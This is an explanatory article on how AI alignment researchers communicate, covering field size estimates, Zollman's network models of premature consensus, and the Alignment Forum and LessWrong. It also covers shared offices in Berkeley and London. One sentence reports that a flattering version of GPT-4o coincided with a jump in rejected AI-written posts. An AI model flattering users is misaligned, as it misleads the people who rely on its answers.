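# How AI alignment researchers communicate: what is known about the structure of their network

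## What would it mean for a research community to be densely connected?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and public policy. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the danger that draws many people to alignment, which is that advanced systems could seek power for themselves and, at worst, cause an existential catastrophe.

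Alignment researchers learn of each other's work through web forums, shared offices, Slack groups, fellowship cohorts, joint papers and citations. Network epistemology studies, mostly by simulation, how the pattern of communication among inquirers affects what they come to believe. In some of its models, when members of a community see each other's results too quickly, the community settles on a wrong answer too early, so faster communication may not always help the field. How much this should worry alignment researchers depends on how many of them there are and on what connects them.

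### The field and its edges

Conference papers give a rough idea of what the field works on. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers accepted by three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 on AI safety. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a neural network, was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards intended goals, had 457, and work on inputs designed to fool a model had 298. Control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad, had nine. The low count for control mostly reflects where the work is published, since a large part of safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts.

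Headcounts usually start from a list of organisations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. To get the newer technical figure, the author listed 70 organisations and made an informed guess for each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and research output. On the fitted curve, the technical side grew by about 21% a year, which would bring it to roughly 730 people in 2026. Readers named organisations missing from the list. One noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suspected that the current count was too low by 50 to 100%. The author attributed part of the revision to a change in the growth model.

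Other estimates vary around this one. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at around 400 worldwide. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. At the low end, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

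These sources count partly different things. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts by institution, so it leaves out a university researcher who spends only half the week on alignment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also counts by institution, but its list of 35 labs mixes companies such as Anthropic and Meta with nonprofits such as Redwood Research and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* tally counts research articles by subject instead, and two universities lead it: Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua with 588. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* could check the text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and found a connection to a safety organisation or funder that it tracks in only 150 of them. The search will have missed some connections, perhaps a tenth, but this barely changes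 the proportion.

The narrower boundary seems a better starting point for examining the worry about premature agreement. That worry concerns people who choose among the same research directions in light of one another's results. Full-time staff of specialised organisations are more certain to fit that description than everyone who has published on robustness. The narrower boundary includes something like a thousand people, possibly two or three thousand.

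### How sharing can mislead a group

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with an example of four medical researchers and a new treatment. Doctors already understand the old treatment well, and further work with it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers, A to D, initially differ in how strongly they believe the new treatment is better, and each works with the treatment they think is better. C and D therefore try the new one, while A and B stay with the old one.

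Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies a researcher's odds by two-thirds. D begins with a belief of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. Two bad results cut those odds to 0.86 to 1, a belief of 0.46, and D gives up. C gives up too, and A and B never started. Nobody will test the new treatment again, so the mistake will go undiscovered. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

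Now seat the same four in a ring, with C and D on opposite sides so that neither sees the other's trial.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After, if all four share results | After, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D has seen one bad result instead of two, so D keeps testing. The next trial has a 60% chance of a good result, which would bring D back to 0.66. The other three would still need more persuading, but D is still producing evidence, while the fully linked group has stopped.

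The general model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Every researcher knows that one of two options succeeds half the time, but none knows whether the other succeeds slightly more or slightly less often. In each round, every researcher tries the option they believe is better a fixed number of times, then uses Bayes' rule to update on their own results and those of their direct neighbours.

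Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, give Zollman's settings. The better option succeeds with probability 0.501, the researchers think its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499, and each of them makes 1,000 attempts per round. For every batch with *s* successes that a researcher sees,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.501}{0.499}\right)^{2s-1000}$$

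The problem is hard because the results are often misleading. The expected number of successes in a batch is 501, with a standard deviation of about 16, so about 46% of batches have fewer than 500 and wrongly suggest that the better option is worse. About one batch in ten has 480 or fewer. A batch of exactly 480 lowers a researcher's confidence in the better option from 0.50 to 0.46. In a fully connected group everyone sees that batch, so every researcher whose confidence was between 0.50 and 0.54 drops the better option.

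Zollman gave the researchers random starting beliefs and ran each network 10,000 times. A run ended in failure once everyone chose the old option, and in success once everyone was more than 99.99% sure the new one was better. He compared a ring, a complete network in which everyone sees everyone, and a wheel, which is a ring plus one member whom all the others can see. At every group size he tried, the ring was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed.

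He then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible pairs that have a tie) predicted success better than any other common measure, and denser networks did worse. How evenly the ties were distributed made no difference, which suggests that the wheel does worse because of its extra ties, not because it has someone at the centre. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any tie would split the group in two. The fastest networks connected every pair or were missing at most three ties.

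The complete six-person network was less reliable than the most reliable one partly because more of its researchers changed course together. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers switched options in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the better option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

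Even so, the dense groups usually got the answer right. All the six-person networks succeeded in roughly 80 to 90% of runs, though Zollman warns against taking the absolute figures too seriously because they depend on the settings. The only error a group can make is to settle on the old option when the new one is better. If the old option is better, the group always ends up with it, because anyone who tries the new one keeps producing evidence against it.

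Sparse connections can make a community much slower to reach the right answer. With 100 researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. The ring's accuracy advantage also shrinks as groups grow or as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

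A fuller version of the model, from 2010, lets researchers consider any success rate, not just two. Sparse networks again did better, and Rosenstock and colleagues note that strong initial beliefs also protected researchers, because one bad batch of results could not change their minds. But stubborn researchers who also hear little from each other may fail to agree at all. In these models, diversity helps when it lasts long enough for the evidence to come in and then ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Zollman effect" for the finding that communities can do worse by communicating more.

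The history of peptic ulcers looks a lot like this. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two competing explanations, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, so most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Palmer's study was careful and any one doctor could reasonably believe it, but it did damage because nearly all of them believed it at once.

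### Ten researchers, four networks

Density is only one way to measure a network, and a community can look tightly knit by one measure and loose by another. For example, ten researchers, five in Berkeley and five in London, form 45 possible pairs. The table compares four ways of connecting them: a ring, with researchers from the same city next to each other; a wheel, with a Berkeley researcher at the hub and the other nine in a ring; two closed groups, where everyone knows everyone in their own city and a single tie links the two cities; and the complete network, where all 45 pairs are connected.

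| | Ring | Wheel | Two groups | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 10 | 18 | 21 | 45 |
| Density | 22% | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Longest path | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average path | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Clustering | 0 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Highest betweenness (of 36) | 8 | 22.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Same-city ties | 80% | 61% | 95% | 44% |

Path length is the smallest number of ties between one researcher and another. In the ring, the person opposite is five ties away. In the wheel, nobody is more than two ties from anybody else, even though the wheel has fewer ties and a lower density than the two groups. A hub shortens paths without requiring many ties. In a real community, a broadcast channel does much the same. This is a medium, such as a forum front page, through which one item reaches many readers at once.

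The giant component is the largest set of researchers who can all reach one another through a chain of ties. In all four networks, it contains all ten people. In the network with two groups, removing the one transatlantic tie between them shrinks the giant component to five people but lowers density only from 47% to 44%.

Clustering is the share of pairs among a researcher's contacts who are connected to each other, averaged over all researchers. In Zollman's six-person networks, it was the only measure that improved on density alone, and less clustering, like less density, was better. According to Zollman's survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), clustering slows the spread of ideas that people accept on first hearing and speeds up the spread of ideas that they accept only after hearing them from several others.

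Betweenness is how often a researcher lies on the shortest paths between other people. Each person in the example could lie between 36 pairs of others (if a pair has two equally short routes, each counts half). In the two groups, the researchers at either end of the transatlantic tie score 20 and the other eight score zero, though they have only one contact fewer. Betweenness can therefore be high for people who bridge groups and low for the people with the most contacts. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) found such a case among American medical research institutions. Johns Hopkins University had the highest collaboration score, 29, while Washington University had a score of 4 but very high betweenness.

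Homophily is the tendency of ties to join people of the same group, measured here as the share of ties within one city. The baseline for comparison is 44%, the share in the complete network, where 20 of the 45 possible pairs are in the same city. Alternating Berkeley and London researchers around the ring lowers the share from 80% to zero without changing density or path length. Homophily of belief matters more for the worry than homophily of place, and Zollman reports that it leads to lasting polarisation in several models.

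Density also depends on the size of the field. If each of 600 technical researchers followed the results of 20 colleagues, who followed theirs in return, density would be 3.3%. With 3,000 researchers and the same habits, it would be 0.7%. The definition of an alignment researcher can therefore change the density about fivefold, even if nobody behaves differently. A large field can also have short paths despite a very low density. In both of these examples, most pairs of researchers would be within three steps of each other if the ties fell at random.

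Whether density or path length matters depends on whether people pass results on. In Zollman's model they do not. A result reaches only direct neighbours, and it influences people further away only by changing what those neighbours test next, so density is what matters. Real researchers forward papers and repeat what they hear from colleagues, and the more they do so, the more short paths work like direct ties.

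### One community, several networks

A real community also has more than one network. Suppose all ten researchers read the same forum every morning, talk only to people in their own city, and have produced only one paper, written by three of them. Their reading network is complete, and their talking network has a density of 44%. Their co-authorship network has only three of 45 possible ties, or 7%, so someone who measured only co-authorship would conclude that they were isolated.

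In the model, a tie means that one researcher sees another's results before choosing what to do next. Reading papers comes closest to this, provided it happens soon enough. A paper read a year late cannot have affected a project the reader began in the meantime. Reading also tends to go one way, whereas the model's ties carry results in both directions. A well-known author has many readers whose own work the author never sees.

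Researchers can learn of results earlier by talking than by reading, and they also hear about failed experiments that nobody writes up. But conversations are the hardest connections to observe. Co-authors certainly see each other's results as they come in, but only within the joint project, and their co-authorship stays on record long after they have stopped speaking. A citation appears once the citing work is finished, so it suggests that the author knew of a result by then but doesn't show whether they knew when they chose the project.

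Ties also differ in what passes along them. Researchers in the model share how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. A forum post more often contains its author's conclusion, with some of the evidence. If ten people read the same confident post and then hear each other repeat it, they may treat it as ten independent reasons to drop an approach. The model doesn't include that mistake. Joint papers and citations are the easiest records to count, but they are also the furthest from the kind of tie the model describes. *What holds AI safety together?*, for example, maps 1,815 authors through 200 joint papers, which shows who has worked with whom but not whose results each author was reading at the time.

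## How do results travel on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong?

Reading is the tie most like the one in Zollman's model, and much of the public writing that alignment researchers read is on two linked websites. LessWrong is a forum about rationality and AI that anyone can join. The Alignment Forum is for technical alignment research; anyone can read it, but only members can post. A team at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both sites on a single database.

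The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the team announced a beta on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October. The founders wanted to avert a catastrophe from unaligned AI. They thought an online hub would help most, because established researchers could discuss new ideas there and newcomers could learn from them.

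Before that, the core ideas spread mainly through conversations with a few people. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure estimates that learning the field from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Those are the organisation's own figures, but Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

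The founders also hoped the forum could serve some of the functions of journals and conferences. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, lists among the forum's advantages immediate publication and a voting system that serves as a kind of peer review. The forum was part of what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as an intellectual ecosystem that researchers built for themselves outside academia.

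### From draft to front page

Suppose a doctoral student finds that a popular interpretability method stops working on larger models and wants to tell other alignment researchers. A member of the AI Alignment Forum could publish the result there immediately, and the software would copy it to LessWrong. But the student isn't a member, and the Forum has only 50 to 100 members, by its own account.

The student can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, non-members can also submit work to the Alignment Forum directly. LessWrong publishes the submission while moderators decide, within three days, whether to accept it to the Alignment Forum. If they reject it, they give a reason of at least one sentence. Everything on the Alignment Forum is therefore also on LessWrong, but most LessWrong posts never reach the Alignment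 Forum. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong's discussion of AI risk, explains that moderators also manually check posts by first-time contributors to LessWrong.

In a 2021 discussion, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator said that a few users did almost all of the promotion from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post. The active promoters have high betweenness because they connect people who write on LessWrong to those who read only the Alignment Forum, though researchers who read LessWrong can find the posts there themselves.

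Once the post is up, votes determine how many people notice it. Votes add to an author's karma, a reputation score, and users with more karma cast stronger votes. The two sites keep separate scores, so a post can do well with LessWrong's readers and poorly with the Alignment Forum's members. *Review AI Alignment posts*, written by one of the site's organisers after conversations with researchers and funders, reports that many people in the field would like something more thorough than votes. The organiser had hesitated to set up an official review because the field had few shared standards of quality.

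Votes also affect where posts appear on the front page. *LW Frontpage Experiments!* explains that LessWrong ranks its latest posts with the algorithm used by Hacker News, a site for programmers. The algorithm weighs a post's votes against its age, so a post that gets few votes early on soon drops down the list. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a later default that took half its posts from the latest list and half from a recommendation engine that used each reader's history.

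LessWrong's recommendation engine at first recommended the posts most likely to attract clicks. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes requiring half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30% to be more than a month old, even though readers then clicked less. With those limits, about two in five posts on the default page would have been over a month old. This makes the front page less effective at spreading new results.

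In 2025 the team added a feed that mixes new posts and comments with ones from the archive. One reason, according to *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, is that readers can sample a sentence or a paragraph before deciding whether to open a post. This also means some readers will see the student's conclusion without the experiment behind it.

Readers then comment on the post. A comment on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, but a comment on LessWrong reaches the Alignment Forum only if someone promotes it. In 2021 a moderator said that relevant, high-quality comments were usually promoted within a day, though one regular Alignment Forum user had never realised that this happened. Two researchers reading the same post on different sites can therefore see different objections, and a comment pointing out any flaw in the student's experiment may reach only one of them.

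### The dispute over membership

That 2021 discussion began with a complaint from a doctoral student working on interpretability, who had applied to join the Alignment Forum three times without receiving a reply. The student had also written a review of 70 interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. Shen posted it on the Alignment Forum, but the student couldn't reply to comments there, which a moderator later attributed to a bug. The moderators still declined to make the student a member after the review came out.

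The student thought the Alignment Forum was losing useful contributors unnoticed. The student expected academics who already considered AI safety a fringe subject to think less of it if they heard that they could only join the discussion by posting on a rationality forum and hoping for promotion. The student also thought the forum might look like an old boys' club because membership depended so heavily on trust.

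The Alignment Forum's moderators restricted membership mainly to keep quality high. When they set up the site, almost every researcher they consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because open forums on the internet are usually poor. Members can also promote other people's work, so the moderators compared membership to serving on a conference committee or editing a journal. Most people with posts on the forum were not members.

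They also had practical reasons for routing everyone else through LessWrong. They estimated that explaining every decision not to promote something would take two or three full-time staff. Trial memberships would leave people who failed disappointed or angry. A fully separate site might not survive, since earlier alignment forums had attracted too few regular participants. Many researchers already checked LessWrong. A moderator added that outsiders could respond to work there far more easily than to a journal article.

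Some users instead conclude that LessWrong is the real alignment forum, because the Alignment Forum's bar is so high. For a reader, this is nearly true, since LessWrong has all the posts and more of the comments. The Alignment Forum adds a filter, which matters most to researchers who have little time and read only what passes through it.

The filter can also favour some research directions over others. A moderator admitted a possible blind spot about work on making models transparent (interpretability), much of which appeared in computer science journals that the moderators didn't follow closely. Interpretability has since become the largest topic among safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences. If the people who choose what a community reads know one approach better than another, the less familiar approach may seem less promising than it is. This was a single case, though. The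 student's review did reach the Alignment Forum, but the student had no way to answer its readers.

A few months later, in August 2021, the moderators introduced direct submission, the three-day limit and the one-sentence explanation. Membership remained hard to get, but personal contact could help. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator lists three routes: writing comments that members promote, doing alignment work that the moderator knows and thinks is good, or attending certain events.

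### Who writes, and where

The most detailed count of the Alignment Forum's authors ends in early 2022. On 21 March 2022, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the forum, excluding meet-up announcements, for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They compared these with 707 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. To find the papers, they started from a 2020 bibliography and added items from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches.

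Between 2017 and 2022, output across the two sites grew from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400. Most authors wrote fewer than five items, but six wrote more than 60. Alignment Forum posts usually had fewer than five authors, while some of the papers had more than 60. Part of this difference arose because the Alignment Forum didn't let all its users list co-authors until 2019.

Kirchner and colleagues grouped the texts by topic. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar texts lie close together. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. An algorithm then sorted the points into five groups. Three were mainly theoretical, covering the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance, and their texts tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. The other two were applied,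 one on AI agents and one on tools such as language models, and their texts appeared mainly on arXiv.

A few people wrote much of the work in some of these groups. The five most prolific authors on conceptual foundations wrote up to 45% of that group's 988 items, while the top five on tools wrote at most 13% of 593. Both shares are upper limits because a joint item counts once for each author. A researcher who followed the theoretical work in 2022 was therefore often reading the same few people.

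During the Alignment Forum's beta test, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see each type of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New machine-learning research averaged 4.2, close to the 4.4 for new theoretical research, so lack of interest doesn't seem to explain why applied work was scarcer on the forum. Researchers in the applied areas mostly published elsewhere, and people who read only the forum would have missed much of their work.

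In Kirchner and colleagues' first count, the Alignment Forum had three-quarters of the combined output, and the number of papers seemed to fall after 2019. They suspected that their reading lists were out of date, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's main AI section, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of papers grew as fast as the Alignment Forum's output, and the forum's share dropped to about 29%. The program made mistakes in both directions, so the true share is uncertain, but someone who treated the Alignment Forum as the whole field in 2022 could have been overlooking most of it.

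### What has changed since 2022

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of the Alignment Forum's posts, authors or comments for 2025 or 2026. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the same FAQ, still put the membership at 50 to 100 in November 2026, though that number may be out of date. If it still holds, members fell from between a sixth and a third of the technical field in 2022 to between a twelfth and a sixth in 2025, based on the headcounts in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

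Lightcone Infrastructure reports that the number of visitors to LessWrong as a whole nearly doubled in 2025, and sessions and page views rose by about 65%. The amount of new content more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. The number of rejected posts jumped in March, which Lightcone links to the release of an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The moderators built new tools that cut the time they spend on each submission by around 40%.

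LessWrong, which anyone can join, published 748 posts on all subjects in November 2025. Of these, 212 (28%) came from Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley where 41 writers had to publish something every day. This group, working in one building, wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. The subjects ranged well beyond alignment, so these numbers are only weak evidence about research.

The best figures on discussion of AI risk in particular are older. *From Paperclips to Bombs* covers LessWrong posts tagged for AI risk and alignment from November 2021 to November 2023. In that period, 454 authors wrote 901 posts, about two each, and 1,622 people wrote 12,768 comments, about 14 per post. Over its first three years, the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or between four and five comments per post. The periods and topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests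 that much of the argument about a post takes place on LessWrong.

The biggest change for readers may be that LessWrong now recommends posts based on what each person has read. In 2018, two people who opened the front page on the same day saw much the same list. The team turned to personalized recommendations as the volume of writing grew, and two researchers with different interests may now see quite different pages. In its appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said the change was necessary but the new feed was unfinished, since it still showed too many old posts and too little recent discussion.

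### One epistemic community?

Sociologists have taken an interest in these forums too. Shazeda Ahmed studied the field with several colleagues while she was at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In their 2024 account, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority. An epistemic community is a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

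Ahmed and colleagues looked at career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP's notice for a talk on the research. In their account, the forums help to build the community, and the community's research supports the ideas that hold it together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography and draws on it to warn that close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on reputation could produce a monoculture, in which everyone approaches problems the same way.

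Newcomers who start from the same reading list will share some assumptions before they meet. The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ recommends four series of posts to newcomers. One reader who found the page in late 2021 began with *Embedded Agency* only because it was at the top, and found it a confusing introduction. The reader didn't know that there was anything important to read beyond the list. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

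Ahmed and colleagues' evidence is useful for showing how such habits form, but it can't show how many researchers have them or how quickly a new result spreads. People can also share values and vocabulary while disagreeing about which research is worth doing. In Zollman's model, the search ends too early when people agree about which research is worth doing.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* comes closer to measuring whether the community moves together. The study compared each of 884 posts with 32 example sentences about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, and 32 about tangible risks, such as people using chatbots to write malware. It then sorted the posts by which set they were closer to. Discussion moved clearly towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote across the whole range, so the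 shift didn't come from one of two camps growing relative to the other.

This fits the idea of a single community, but it doesn't show that the forum caused the change. People on and off LessWrong heard about ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers who had never read each other's posts might have changed topics just as quickly. The method is also fairly crude and was checked by hand on only 40 posts.

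### Many readers, few conversations

Forums can connect researchers who never speak to each other. If 600 researchers all read the same ten posts in a week, by ten different authors among them, only about 1.7% of the possible reading ties would exist, because nobody would see the work of the other 590. But all of them would have the same ten results in mind when deciding what to do next.

If each researcher instead followed ten colleagues chosen at random, the density would still be 1.7%, but a misleading result would reach about ten people rather than nearly everyone. The others would carry on with their own work, and some of them might produce the evidence that corrects it. A broadcast channel can therefore mislead a field in the way Palmer's ulcer study did, even when the community's network has a low density.

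Zollman's results don't show how much harm, if any, a few widely read authors do. In his six-person networks, it made no difference how evenly the ties were distributed, but the best-connected researcher in a network that small reaches only five others. He didn't test a network in which ten authors reach 600 people, and in his model everyone keeps running their own trials. A popular post could matter more than his results imply if it persuades most of a field to stop testing an approach, or less if its readers mostly work on something else.

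How results travel depends heavily on how much researchers' reading overlaps. If two researchers each read 40 of the 748 posts that LessWrong published in November 2025, they would have all 40 in common if both chose the posts with the most votes, but only about two if each chose at random. A front page ranked by votes tends to increase the overlap, and personal recommendations tend to reduce it. Nobody has published figures on how much alignment researchers' reading overlaps.

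Data on posting can't fill that gap. They show who wrote something and when, and comments show who replied, but most readers leave no public trace, so a network based on comments would miss almost all the reading. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, counts about 70 million additional visits to LessWrong posts since 2017 and about 100,000 additional comments, or one comment for every 700 visits.

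Traffic figures include far too many people to show how many alignment researchers read a post. *From Paperclips to Bombs* cites an estimate of nearly 1.7 million visits to LessWrong a month, while the alignment field has perhaps a few thousand people. A visit also doesn't show that the visitor finished the post, and a researcher who never opened it may have read the result on arXiv or heard about it from a colleague.

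Surveys give slightly more direct evidence. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 350 people it considered to be doing promising work on catastrophic risks, including AI. Respondents chose the four influences that had mattered most to them from a long list. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that about 40 chose LessWrong, not counting the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours. Eli Rose, who worked on the survey, warns that respondents were likely to have had good experiences with the groups on the list. The survey also covered influences on careers and work over several years, so it can't show who read a particular result in time to act on it.

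The best evidence probably already exists in LessWrong's records. The site recommends posts based on a person's history, so it has to track which posts logged-in users open. With users' consent, someone could match those records to a list of alignment researchers and measure how many opened the same post within, say, a week of its publication.

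## What ties form in shared offices in Berkeley and London?

A few hundred people who work on AI safety now use a handful of shared offices in Berkeley and London, where the host usually provides lunch and often dinner. A researcher there may hear about a result over a meal without reading the forum post about it.

We need separate evidence to show that people who share an office talk to each other and that people who talk come to agree. A keycard log can show that people were in the same building. To find out whether they talked, a researcher would have to record conversations, or at least count new joint projects. Finding out whether they came to agree would mean asking what they believed when they arrived and again later.

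### Who sits where

Lightcone Infrastructure ran the Lightcone Offices in a Berkeley WeWork from August 2021 to March 2023 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. The organization says the offices' format heavily influenced Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared offices that still operate in Berkeley.

Constellation seems to be the largest of these offices today. Its 2026 profile on a job board, The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute*, reports that over 200 people from dozens of organisations use the office each week, and hundreds more make shorter visits each year. An earlier Constellation call for visiting fellows used nearly the same wording but gave a figure of over 100, so the office may have doubled in size. The larger figure probably includes many people who aren't researchers, since Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* still offers contact with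 "over 100 researchers".

Long-term access to Constellation depends partly on already knowing people there, because Constellation offers it to established individuals and organisations in its network whose work fits its mission (*Programs*). Others can come for a short visit or through a fellowship. Visiting fellows bring their own projects, work from the office at least three days a week on average, and can stay for at most six months in any two years. OpenAI offers its safety fellows desks there from September 2026 to February 2027.

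FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. Its parent, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, had been one of three organisations with their main office at Lightcone. About six months after the opening, FAR.AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported around 30 members, mostly from four anchor organisations, and a target of 40 to 50. Members must work on AI safety or something close to it, such as fundraising for the field. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer-term members pay enough to cover the running costs.

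Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone Infrastructure renovated, mostly hosts conferences and residential programmes. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, are there permanently. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that 2025 was the venue's busiest year and that outside organisations put on almost all of the events. *Lighthaven DC*, a proposal for a similar campus in Washington, estimates that the Berkeley site can comfortably hold a conference of about 500. A researcher can meet many people at a weekend event there, but few of them stay after it ends.

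The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues founded it as a base for researchers who couldn't or didn't want to move to California. They pointed out that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, its residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It also hosted six fellowships and other programmes, and individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

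LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* shows that the London office was still running sessions in May 2026, but LISA doesn't seem to have published a headcount for that year. Its founders planned to choose members for research competence, fit with the mission and cultural fit, and to ask mentors, supervisors or employers for references. People who normally work elsewhere can apply as visiting members, according to LISA's *Membership overview*. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion.

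Even the largest of these offices would add little to the density of the whole field's network. If all of Constellation's 200 weekly users worked full-time on AI safety and each talked to every other, they would form 19,900 ties. That is only 3.3% of the 604,450 possible ties in a field of 1,100 people, the 2025 estimate. But density inside the building would be 100%, so a misleading result could reach everyone there within a day. How much harm it did would depend on whether anyone elsewhere was working on the same approach.

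### Ties between the offices

Board members, advisers and visitors connect the offices in the two cities. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, as a trustee of LISA. Henry Sleight, an early member of LISA's advisory board, now works at Constellation. People in such positions can have high betweenness even if they spend little time in either building. Joseph Miller, then an engineer at FAR AI, visited LISA and put questions directly to Arthur Conmy, whose paper Miller was studying for follow-up work.

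Miller describes that conversation in LISA's collection of visitors' accounts. It resembles a tie in Zollman's model because Miller learned more about a result while still deciding what to do with it. Miller also discussed autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, with another researcher at LISA.

Some offices also invite outsiders. LISA hosted a dinner called *Dine & Align* for 30 fellows from two programmes in Cambridge, and 61 people attended. Mox, a shared space in San Francisco, lets staff of partner organisations such as FAR AI and Redwood Research work there free twice a month. One dinner or a day at a guest desk creates a much weaker tie than months of shared lunches, but the example of the two closed groups shows that a single tie can matter a lot when it joins groups that would otherwise have no contact.

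### What happened at the Lightcone Offices

The Lightcone Offices are the best-documented case. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* includes a graph of how many people used a keycard there each week in 2022. The keycard data left out guests, so Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimated that the true number of people was 30 to 50% higher. He also estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices in total, counting guests, parties and the months outside the graph. More than 100 had more or less permanent access.

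The total is larger than the estimated full-time staff of the whole field worldwide in 2022, which was about 400, so many of the users must have been students, visitors or people from the wider effective altruism and rationalist communities. Someone who came to one party also counts the same as someone who worked there every day for a year.

Each month, the offices cost about $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. With about $75,000 a year for Lightcone's own staff, the total was about $1.4 million a year. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be because Lightcone wanted to open quickly and be able to move out at short notice.

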